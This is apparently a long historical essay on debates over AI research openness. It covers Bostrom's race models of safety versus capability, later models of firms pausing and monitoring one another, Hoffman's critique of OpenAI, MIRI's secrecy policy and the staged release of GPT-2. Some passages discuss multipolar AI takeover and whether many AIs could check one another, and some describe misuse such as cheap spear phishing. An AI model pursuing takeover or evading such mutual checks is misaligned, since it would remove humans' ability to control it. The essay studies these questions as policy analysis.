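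The argument also assumes that it matters greatly who finishes first. In a hard takeoff, a team that finishes four months behind may have no further influence. In a slow takeoff, that team could still release its safer system four months later, and customers and governments could choose it over the first one.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Bostrom relied partly on the race model he published with Armstrong and Shulman in 2013. In that model, the team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

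Sharing code makes the teams' capabilities more alike, which has much the same effect as reducing μ, the width of the range of capabilities. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, two teams with an enmity *e* of 1 choose complete safety if μ is 2. If sharing code halves μ to 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent, and it rises further if the shared code lets a third team enter.

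Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A weak team takes more risks because the danger it adds only matters if it wins, and it seldom wins. A strong team probably will win, so it has more to lose by being careless.

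If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose μ is 2 and two strong teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.95, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. If each also knows the other's, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent, because at any higher safety level the runner-up could profitably cut its own safety and win.

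Information can also make the race safer. If the runner-up's capability is 0.7 instead of 1.8, a leader who knows this can take every precaution and still win, so the risk falls from 5 per cent to zero. But with these values of *e* and μ, the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in lopsided ones. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *e* = 1.

| Teams and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
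|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Five teams, μ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

When μ is 10, adding teams makes the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If everyone's capability is public, adding teams makes it more likely that another team is close behind the leader, so the risk more than doubles.

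Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when teams are less hostile and capability matters little, so these results don't make a general case for secrecy. With two teams and both *e* and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Laboratories also can't choose the conditions in the table's safest column, because they can hide their progress from rivals but can hardly avoid learning about it themselves. Bostrom claimed only that openness about capabilities might make the race worse "in some models".

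### What later race models change

Published criticism of the openness paper is hard to find, and Krakovna called the paper thorough. Researchers have more often questioned the race model, and some of their results affect Bostrom's argument.

One objection is that the best team in the 2013 model always wins, although research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with a probability. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning is

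1/(1 + e^(−*md*))

where *d* is its lead in performance, *m* measures how decisive a small lead is, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 50.

Teams have much less reason to cut safety for a small lead when the lead barely changes their odds of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. Someone who expects a hard takeoff might think small leads will be decisive, since the first team to start one could win everything. But if several teams are trying uncertain methods and any of them might get lucky, telling rivals about progress is less dangerous than in the 2013 model.

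They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the losing state's effect on safety increases relative to the winner's. This supports Bostrom's concern about shared code, because a team that finishes second with the same program can run it too.

A shorter lead may not always be worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race in which states can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model, a wide gap between rivals lowers the risk when their enmity is low but raises it when their enmity is high. A state far behind a bitter enemy may have little to lose by taking risks. Helping it catch up could make it more careful, the opposite of what Bostrom feared.

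An experiment with human players gives this some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. A short game cannot show how a company would behave when its survival is at stake, but the result suggests that trailing teams are a concern as well as the leader.

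A leader might also exchange knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models competition between a leader and a laggard, in which the laggard sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain needs no outside enforcement, but it depends on selective sharing, so a leader that has already published everything cannot offer it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, most directly challenges Bostrom's claim about pausing. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their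 profits.

If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, where α is what a firm gains from its own progress and β is what it loses from its rival's. If both keep level with safety research, profits grow at only *g* times that rate but there is no risk. Two firms that have just reached the safety limit together therefore do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing when

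λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

where λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing. For example, if racing would make profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety research can keep up with half of full speed, they should prefer the slower pace once the risk exceeds 5 per cent a year.

Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms race when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, each will hold back if it expects the other to, but they may also both race. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, though holding back still is. So a firm with no lead may still be able to pause, because its rival fears the disaster too.

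This depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build a lead before the other responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favoured transparency about capabilities, whereas in the 2013 model transparency often does harm. The difference comes largely from timing. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so they can respond to information about a close rival only by taking fewer precautions from the start. Firms that can change speed later can use the same information to check that the rival is also holding back.

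*Racing to Ruin* (2026) uses a related model and reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring. When the danger is high compared with profits, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe one another well, each continues in the hope that its rivals will stop.

Bostrom's worry about a large pool of competitors remains. The game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has only two firms, and both understand the risk. Publishing code could bring in a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary and so has no reason to slow down. Having more firms may also shift the industry's effort toward speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites such a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who assumed that the industry's total resources stayed the same as it split into more firms.

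These models support openness about progress most strongly, because it helps rivals agree to hold back. They provide much less support for sharing code, which may increase the number of rivals who have to agree.

### Who gains when ideas are public

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it less likely that one developer will become powerful enough to keep all the benefits. But he thought that who won would depend on whether hardware or ideas were scarcer.

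If everyone has the same algorithms and computing power is scarce, influence goes to those who can buy the most computers, mostly governments and people who are already rich. Bostrom pointed out that some people might prefer this result, though it seems a poor one for a project meant to empower everyone. Computing power is spread across many countries and governments can control it to some extent, whereas a secret breakthrough could give enormous power to whichever small group made it.

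If ideas are scarce, openness favours small groups. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that a person working alone for *y* years finds a particular idea is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

and the chance of finding all *k* is *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who share their results has a chance of

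*q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*)

for each idea and *q*^*k* for all of them.

If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 9.5 per cent chance of finding a single idea and a group of ten has about a 63 per cent chance, so the group is 6.6 times as likely to succeed. If the AI requires three ideas and nobody outside the group shares anything, the lone researcher's chance falls to less than 0.1 per cent and the group's falls to about 25 per cent. The group is then about 290 times as likely to succeed, although it is only ten times as large.

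Now suppose that two of the three ideas are public, so both sides need only the last one. Publication multiplies the group's chance of building the AI by two and a half and the lone researcher's by about 110. The group's chance therefore falls from 290 times the lone researcher's to 6.6 times.

There are usually more small groups than large ones. A hundred people might be working separately alongside the group of ten. If all three ideas are secret, the chance that any of the hundred will build the AI in the time allowed is only about 8 per cent. If only the last idea is missing, one of the hundred is almost certain to find it, and the chance that one of them finds it before the group of ten does is 100 in 110, or about 91 per cent.

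A lone inventor could use the idea only if he had enough computing power. Bostrom considered a hardware overhang, in which developers already have more computing power than the first advanced AI needs and lack only the right algorithm. If the missing algorithm sets off a hard takeoff, openness would make it more likely that a small group gains control of the future, the outcome OpenAI's founders had proposed openness to prevent. Bostrom did not know whether hardware or ideas would limit progress, so he did not claim to know whether openness would strengthen or weaken existing powers.

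### One coordinated world or many powers

The political problem includes both preventing monopoly and handling technologies with which a single user could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thought handling such technologies might require a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. The alternative is a multipolar world, with several independent powers and no one who can settle their disputes.

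A singleton could be a democratic world government as well as a dictatorship, because the definition leaves open how many people have a say in its decisions. Someone can therefore oppose a small group's control of AI and still want a singleton. Bostrom expected openness to make both such control and a singleton less likely, and he regarded the lower chance of a singleton as a serious disadvantage.

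His main reason was that attack may become easier than defence. For example, mature biotechnology might make it cheap to create an organism that can devastate the natural environment, but prohibitively expensive to protect against it. If many independent powers could make the organism, one of them would probably release it eventually, by accident, in a war or while attempting blackmail. Even if biotechnology favours defence, some other technology that superintelligent AI invents might not. Countries could agree to restrict such a technology, and Bostrom thought this might be easier if fewer of them had advanced AI to begin with.

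He also worried about the treatment of digital minds, meaning programs that have experiences and whose welfare matters. An employer could copy a digital worker as long as each new copy earned more than its electricity and hardware cost. Competition between the copies would drive their earnings down to that cost, so they would have to work as hard as possible just to keep running. If one country passed laws to protect them, employers could move the programs elsewhere almost instantly, so this treatment might be impossible to stop in a multipolar world.

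Both arguments show what a good singleton could do, but not that the world would get one. A singleton under a tyrant could suppress dangerous organisms while exploiting digital workers, with no outside power to resist it. Bostrom's view that losing the chance of a singleton is bad therefore depends on how likely the singleton is to be decent, which he did not estimate.

Bostrom thought the founders' argument that many AIs would restrain one another was "quite problematic". The existence of many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will protect people. Many modern humans competed with one another in prehistory, but this did little to protect the other human species alive at the time.

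Openness might even weaken the protection that having many AIs could provide, because laboratories that build on the same public code may all end up with the same flaw. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that well-behaved AGIs would correct a bad one, but this depends on the well-behaved AGIs not having the same flaw.

AIs that work properly on their own might also fail in combination. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. Those programs were very simple, and Bostrom thought systems capable of planning and strategy might interact in ways even harder to foresee. A balance between such systems could also end if one of them made a breakthrough.

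He added that if having many AIs did help with control, a single developer might be better able to provide them, because it could make sure they were equally strong. Its AIs might be too similar to one another, but so might AIs from separate developers who had copied the same code.

Bostrom did describe conditions in which the founders' argument would work. He suggested that AIs of the same design might still check one another if they had different goals. Separate developers would give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer would want all its AIs to serve its own goals. The AIs might then compete for human customers and investors much as companies do, with none strong enough to take over alone or in alliance with others.

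Companies compete peacefully partly because a state enforces the law. Bostrom thought that without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to seek safety by siding with whichever large power they expected to win. So the founders' plan needs a government that can control many powerful AIs, and such a government may already be close to the kind of central authority they hoped to avoid.

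### What outsiders can contribute

The best argument that openness helps with the control problem is that outsiders might notice dangers the developers had missed. But Bostrom observed that outsiders who can examine an AI to make it safer can also make it more capable. To help on balance, openness would have to improve safety more than it improved capability.

He thought it might, since developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about performance. He compared the question to a dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily. Flu researchers were judging how useful and dangerous their own work was, while epidemiologists in a neighbouring field could judge it from outside.

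Outsiders may also care more about safety. Everyone benefits if an AI is safe, but its developer gets most of the profit if it is powerful, so the developer's staff have a stronger private reason to work on capabilities. Independent researchers and their funders do not share that reason, though Bostrom noted that a volunteer might still find capabilities work more enjoyable or a better way to show off his skill.

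The argument reverses for an unusually unselfish and careful team, because outsiders would make it less so. Bostrom warned that this exception is easy to abuse, since most groups will think they are unusually careful whether they are or not. OpenAI's founders faced the same temptation as anyone else.

Openness could make government control of AI more or less likely, depending on what a laboratory discloses. If it reveals what its AI can do, officials can see when and where to step in, which makes them more likely to nationalise the project. But if it publishes the code, developers in many countries can continue the work, and a government has less to seize. Bostrom leaned toward thinking that greater foresight would help with the political problem, though he said the value of government control depends on who would otherwise be in charge.

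Bostrom also thought that a lasting commitment to share could create goodwill, which would help with both control and politics. But developers who make that commitment by publishing code also narrow the gap between competitors.

Bostrom favoured letting outsiders help with safety while a laboratory kept sensitive details private. This allows outside scrutiny without full publication, but the laboratory chooses the researchers and can refuse the most critical ones, whereas anyone can examine public code. Bostrom did not discuss this weakness at length.

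Close competition could also make such access less common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would make it harder to have a robust public debate about the risks. If sharing code narrows the gap between rivals, developers might reveal less about their next system, leaving outsiders less able to scrutinize it.

### How the verdict depends on who counts

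Bostrom tentatively concluded against openness about code and science in the last stage of AI development. On the control problem, he weighed the harm of a closer race, in which developers lose the ability to pause or accept a slower system, against the benefit of outside scrutiny. He did not quantify either, but much of the scrutiny is available without publishing code, and the closer race is harder to avoid. On the political problem, he found it attractive that openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise AI. He still thought the effects of a closer race were bad on balance, mainly because it would make a singleton less likely.

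That judgement assumes that the aim is to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. Bostrom recognised that someone who mainly cares about people alive today could reach a different conclusion. Almost 1 per cent of the population was dying each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay would deprive nearly that share of living people of the chance of a much longer life.

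A rough calculation shows how far apart the two views are. Suppose that openness brings superintelligence forward by a year and that superintelligence, if nothing goes wrong, ends nearly all deaths. Someone who counts only present people could accept almost one extra percentage point of extinction risk to gain that year. Someone who gives future people equal weight, and expects humanity to last a million years, would see a year's delay as the loss of about a millionth of that future, and so could accept only about 0.0001 extra percentage points.

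A closer race may also look better to people who mainly want a share of AI's benefits for themselves. A future civilisation could have such vast resources that even a tiny share would give a person almost everything they could want. Getting any share at all would then matter far more to them than its size. If openness makes it more likely that everybody benefits, it could be worth some added risk to them even if it did not bring AI any sooner.

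But people alive today would also die in a disaster, so this view doesn't justify unlimited risk. Bostrom expected that a little more openness would speed up progress only modestly. If it brought superintelligence forward by a month, it would save less than 0.1 per cent of living people. Losing six months of safety work could easily raise the risk of extinction by more than that. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore favour openness at the end of the race only if they thought monopoly seriously endangered those people.

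## The turn toward restricted publication, 2017–2018

Bostrom's objections to openness concerned the final stage of AI development, which most people thought was decades away. In 2017 and 2018, researchers and funders began to ask what laboratories should withhold before then. OpenAI announced that it expected to publish less, and MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private. Some people wanted this change because they feared that criminals, terrorists and governments would misuse AI, and others because they feared that published research would help someone build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it.

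### Hoffman's case against OpenAI

In April 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI was worsening the problem its founders had set out to solve. He first supposed that OpenAI and its competitor DeepMind were doing work that could lead to superintelligence. In his account, DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous, but with a credible rival close behind, it would be tempted to skip steps. Each laboratory would also trust itself more than the other, so if one saw the other rushing, it would have a reason to rush too. OpenAI's published results would help more competitors catch up, and some of those competitors might care less about safety than either laboratory.

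Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was doing anything highly relevant to superintelligence. In that case he approved of OpenAI's publishing, because it gave useful technology to everyone. But he objected that OpenAI presented ordinary AI research as a way to make superintelligence safe, which drew money, talent and attention away from groups working directly on the control problem. His argument against openness therefore applies only if at least one laboratory's work was highly relevant to superintelligence, which he considered less likely, though the consequences would be far worse.

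Several readers doubted that there was a race between two laboratories. One pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu had research groups older than OpenAI, and Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind's importance. Andrew Schreiber thought DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one and then won 60 games in a row against other professionals. Schreiber expected governments in Asia to respond with large investments. If he was right, a laboratory can intensify a race just by demonstrating its system.

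Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI and Hoffman's former housemate, wrote the most thorough reply, speaking only for himself. He agreed that coordination is generally harder with more groups, but thought a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to harm it. He asked what Hoffman would do in Musk's position if he believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively. Christiano suspected that they really disagreed about whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well.

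Christiano also agreed that openness makes coordination harder by helping more people do AI research, but he thought the effect was small. In his view, a monopoly on AI development had always been unlikely, and future competitors would depend much more on hardware and skilled researchers than on access to research results from 2017. He thought openness might even make competitors more cooperative, but he accepted that an unconditional commitment to publish everything could become a problem.

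The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in June 2017, counts against part of this reply. OpenAI used it a year later in its first GPT model, and most leading language models have used it since. Access to a 2017 result therefore mattered a great deal to later competitors, although they also needed the hardware and staff that Christiano had emphasised. But the paper came from Google, so it does not show that OpenAI's openness was unusually dangerous.

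Readers also disagreed about how open OpenAI was. One had heard from people close to the laboratory that it was open in name only, and another noted that Sutskever and Brockman had said they would not release dangerous work. But a third had recently heard Musk tell a conference that AI needed to be democratised. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity" and thought critics should respond to what OpenAI publicly promised. He could not have known that Musk had privately agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI did not have to share its science.

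A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* added some arguments for openness. Rivals who suspect a secret breakthrough may try to steal it or sabotage the project, and they have less reason to do so if the work is public. Working in public also gives some proof that a developer isn't planning to impose its values on everyone else. The commenter remained torn, however. Another commenter thought OpenAI's Gym and Universe had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up AI.

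### Open Philanthropy's grant

Hoffman was also objecting to Open Philanthropy's recommendation to grant OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

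Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the funder expected its partnership with OpenAI to achieve more than the money itself. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably have much more influence than a group that only studied risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage safety research and policy analysis.

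Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's 2015 emphasis on distributing AI broadly. It thought broad distribution might reduce risk, but that laboratories might instead need to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By March 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, because OpenAI had published material more consistent with this caution. OpenAI was therefore already moving away from its broadest promises before Karnofsky joined the board, so his influence cannot explain the whole change.

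Open Philanthropy gave much less to groups that specialised in AI risk than to OpenAI. It granted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017), and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute about $2 million (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017).

The grant also raised a question about personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Commenting on Hoffman's essay, Sarah Constantin wrote that this looked like nepotism from the outside. She later added that friends in a small field will naturally consider one another for grants, but that funders should then judge candidates by impersonal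 criteria.

In a follow-up, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that the $30 million grant was so small beside OpenAI's billion-dollar endowment that the laboratory must have wanted something else, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Future donors might take the grant as a sign that safety experts approved of OpenAI. A reader called Aceso Under Glass saw no evidence that OpenAI needed the endorsement, since it had famous founders and no trouble hiring. Another pointed out that donors had only pledged the billion dollars. This was a good objection, because OpenAI said in 2024 that Musk had given it less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. Hoffman's answer was that if the money did matter to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand a laboratory that he thought increased the danger.

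### Misuse by people

Hoffman was worried about AI that nobody could control. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February, instead considered how people might deliberately misuse AI that already existed or could plausibly exist within five years. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. Its 26 authors included academics, security specialists, three people from OpenAI and one from Open Philanthropy.

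*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* divided the threats into digital, physical and political. Hackers could automate their attacks, and a terrorist could hide a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognises the victim's face. Governments could use AI to monitor citizens, and propagandists could use it to produce convincing fake videos. In each area, AI could make attacks cheaper, more precise and harder to trace, and make new kinds of attack possible.

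Spear phishing shows how making an attack cheaper can enlarge an existing threat. The attacker studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from someone the victim knows. Suppose each message costs $20 in labour and succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The attacker makes money only if a successful fraud brings in more than $400. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents without changing the success rate, the attacker can profit from anyone who would lose more than $2.

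Published research matters here because software spreads easily. Brundage and colleagues noted that other people often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, though powerful computers and drones were harder to obtain. They therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings, and suggested several possible arrangements:

- **Risk assessment before publication.** Researchers in sensitive areas, such as computer security, would consider how people might misuse a result before deciding how much to publish.
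- **Central access.** A provider would let customers use a system, for example to recognise images, without giving them its technical details.
- **Selective sharing.** Researchers would give some results only to organisations that met standards for security and ethics. Trusted groups might share an AI tool that finds software flaws, for instance, without making it public.

The authors offered these as questions for further study, without recommending any outright. They wondered whether risk assessment was premature, since nobody yet knew which research was most relevant to security. They also asked how long central access would remain useful as cheaper computing and more data let others build the same tools.

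Central access would achieve part of what OpenAI's founders wanted, because many people could use a system while the provider could still refuse a customer like Dr. Evil. But the provider could also refuse anyone else, so central access would not solve the political problem.

Brundage and colleagues thought that some researchers would not comply with restrictions and that well-funded attackers could steal code. They expected restrictions to work better against less capable people, and cited deepfakes, the fake pornographic videos that people began making with face-swapping software in late 2017. Reddit and other sites then cracked down on discussion of the technique. Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed its spread among less sophisticated users, but they gave no measurements.

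"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, warned that companies might use fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that really protected their business. It therefore called on laboratories that withheld work to explain why publicly. OpenAI's emails show why such explanations matter. Weeks before the report appeared, Karpathy had told Musk that doing research in the open might be helping Google for free, which gave OpenAI a competitive reason to publish less.

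### What computer security could teach AI researchers

The idea of delaying publication came partly from computer security. A researcher who discovers a flaw in widely used software commonly tells the affected company first, so that it can write a repair, called a patch. The researcher publishes the details once the company has had time to distribute it. Attackers may learn about the flaw then, but users who have installed the patch are safe from it, and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

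This practice carries over most easily to flaws in AI systems. For example, an attacker might alter a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software mistakes it for something else. A researcher who discovers the trick can warn the car's manufacturer before publishing it. But Brundage and colleagues did not know what the equivalent of a patch would be, because many such weaknesses had no known fix. They also asked whether people should assume that AI systems were vulnerable until proven secure, in which case private warnings might be unnecessary.

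The comparison with computer security is weaker when researchers develop a new ability instead of finding a flaw. Researchers who find a flaw normally keep it secret until the company has had a chance to fix it. A program that imitates voices could help a fraudster deceive anyone with a telephone, and no company can fix that with a software update. The program's developer could warn banks to stop recognising customers by voice and wait for them to change their systems, but it would be much harder to decide when the wider public was ready. Brundage and colleagues expected protecting people from manipulation to be harder than protecting computers from hacking. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous ability may therefore never reach a point at which it can safely publish.

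They also saw a warning in governments' attempts to control exports of encryption software and security tools, which had run into difficulties. Like encryption, AI consists largely of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses. The authors thought governments might therefore try the same controls on AI, and advised them to avoid this or proceed very cautiously.

### Why the two fears require different restrictions

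Brundage and colleagues left out the danger that competing developers would neglect safety, although they called it real, important and urgent. Their proposals therefore do little to answer Hoffman's objection.

To prevent misuse, a laboratory mainly needs to keep easily used tools away from people who could not build them. A face-swapping program, for example, is easy to misuse but hardly brings superintelligence closer. A laboratory that wants to avoid speeding up the arrival of uncontrolled AI needs to keep useful ideas from other skilled developers. A mathematical paper on a better general learning method might help a rival laboratory even if a fraudster could not use it.

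Central access works better against misuse than against acceleration. The provider can block a customer who sends fraudulent messages, but a rival that tries the service learns what is possible and can begin work on its own version. Public warnings raise a similar problem. To persuade banks to prepare for voice imitation, a laboratory may have to demonstrate how good it is, which could encourage competitors to build a better version.

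The dangers of deliberate misuse and accidents overlap more as AI becomes more capable. Brundage and colleagues imagined future systems that would take little expertise to use and would pursue whatever goals their users gave them. Releasing such a system could enable a deliberate attack and also let a careless person start something nobody could stop. In 2018, though, a laboratory deciding whether to publish a particular result usually had to consider the two dangers separately.

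### OpenAI's Charter

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in developing AGI. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

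The word "safely" in the 2015 announcement had allowed exceptions to openness, but readers could reasonably expect those exceptions to be rare. In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less as its work advanced. It had publicly adopted much of the view Sutskever had expressed privately to Musk two years earlier. The plan also resembled Bostrom's advice, since OpenAI would share less about how to build powerful AI and more about how to make it safe.

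The phrase "safety and security" covers accidents as well as misuse, but OpenAI did not explain how it would weigh them. It also did not say in the Charter who would decide what to withhold or how much evidence of danger they would need. Outsiders would therefore depend on the kind of public explanation that Brundage and colleagues had asked laboratories to give.

The Charter also partly addresses Hoffman's worry about racing. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to hurry. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and according to Hoffman, competing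 laboratories tend to trust themselves more than each other.

### MIRI makes secrecy the default

In November 2018, MIRI went further than OpenAI, which still published most of its research but expected to withhold more over time. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

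MIRI's reason had more to do with the pace of AI development than with criminals. Its researchers were trying to understand the basic principles of intelligent systems well enough to design ones that people could control. The same insights might help someone build a more powerful AI, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will. Publishing one could shorten the time left to solve the control problem. Soares also thought researchers would avoid promising lines of thought if they constantly had to worry about whether a new idea would be safe to share. If research was private by default, they could think first and consider publication later, and they would spend less time explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders.

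The policy made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. MIRI's staff could criticise one another, but they had chosen to work together and shared many assumptions. MIRI now kept private the kind of work that Bostrom had most wanted laboratories to share. Secrecy also weakened one of Alexander's reasons for praising the institute, because Dr. Good cannot save time with safety research he has never seen. MIRI could still share its research with him privately, but only if it recognised him in time and he trusted work that few others had checked.

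Recruitment was another difficulty. MIRI was trying to hire more researchers and engineers, but candidates had little chance to read its newest work before deciding whether to join. If they later left, they might have few publications to show another employer. Donors also could not easily judge what their money was producing.

Whether these drawbacks were justified depends partly on how much one small institute could speed up AI. Christiano had argued that computing hardware and skilled researchers mattered more than access to current results, which would mean that MIRI's papers posed little danger. MIRI put more weight on the possibility that a few basic insights could make a large difference. It kept publishing some theoretical work, including *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays published that autumn about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about.

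In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. Most of the work was private, so people outside the institute could not examine what had gone wrong or tell whether earlier criticism would have helped.

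## How OpenAI withheld and then released GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less. Ten months later, on 14 February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but released only a much smaller version. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. It gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A user can type an opening sentence and let the model continue for a page or more.

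OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of GPT-2, that it had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get readable text, its researchers chose pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, or numerical weights. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of the first GPT, with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much training data.

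Researchers were impressed that GPT-2 did well on tests it had received no special training for. One of them, LAMBADA, asks for the missing last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without having followed the whole passage. GPT-2 got 63 per cent right, against a previous record of 59 per cent and more than 95 per cent for people. Its gain was much larger on another measure, perplexity, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the correct words:

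perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* correct words. A perplexity of 99, the previous record on LAMBADA, means that a model is about as unsure as someone choosing among 99 equally likely words. GPT-2 reduced this to 8.6, while people score between 1 and 2.

GPT-2 was far worse than specialised systems at answering questions, translating and summarising. Its stories sometimes repeated themselves, changed subject abruptly or described fires burning under water. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI also admitted that it had chosen the published samples by hand, though it thought they were fairly representative.

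GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) lists a version of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published, with 405 billion parameters, about 260 times as many as GPT-2. At four bytes per parameter, GPT-2's weights take up about 6 gigabytes and fit in the memory of an ordinary laptop. The cost of computing would therefore hinder hardly anyone who had the weights, though several of Alexander's critics had expected it to keep dangerous AI away from most people.

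### What OpenAI held back, and why

In February OpenAI published a technical paper, the weights of the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the larger models, the code for training them and the data set.

OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding GPT-2 were almost entirely about misuse by people. It thought others might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate people online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The announcement raised the same concern as the 2018 report on malicious use, that AI would make existing kinds of attack cheaper. Miles Brundage, the report's first author, co-wrote the announcement.

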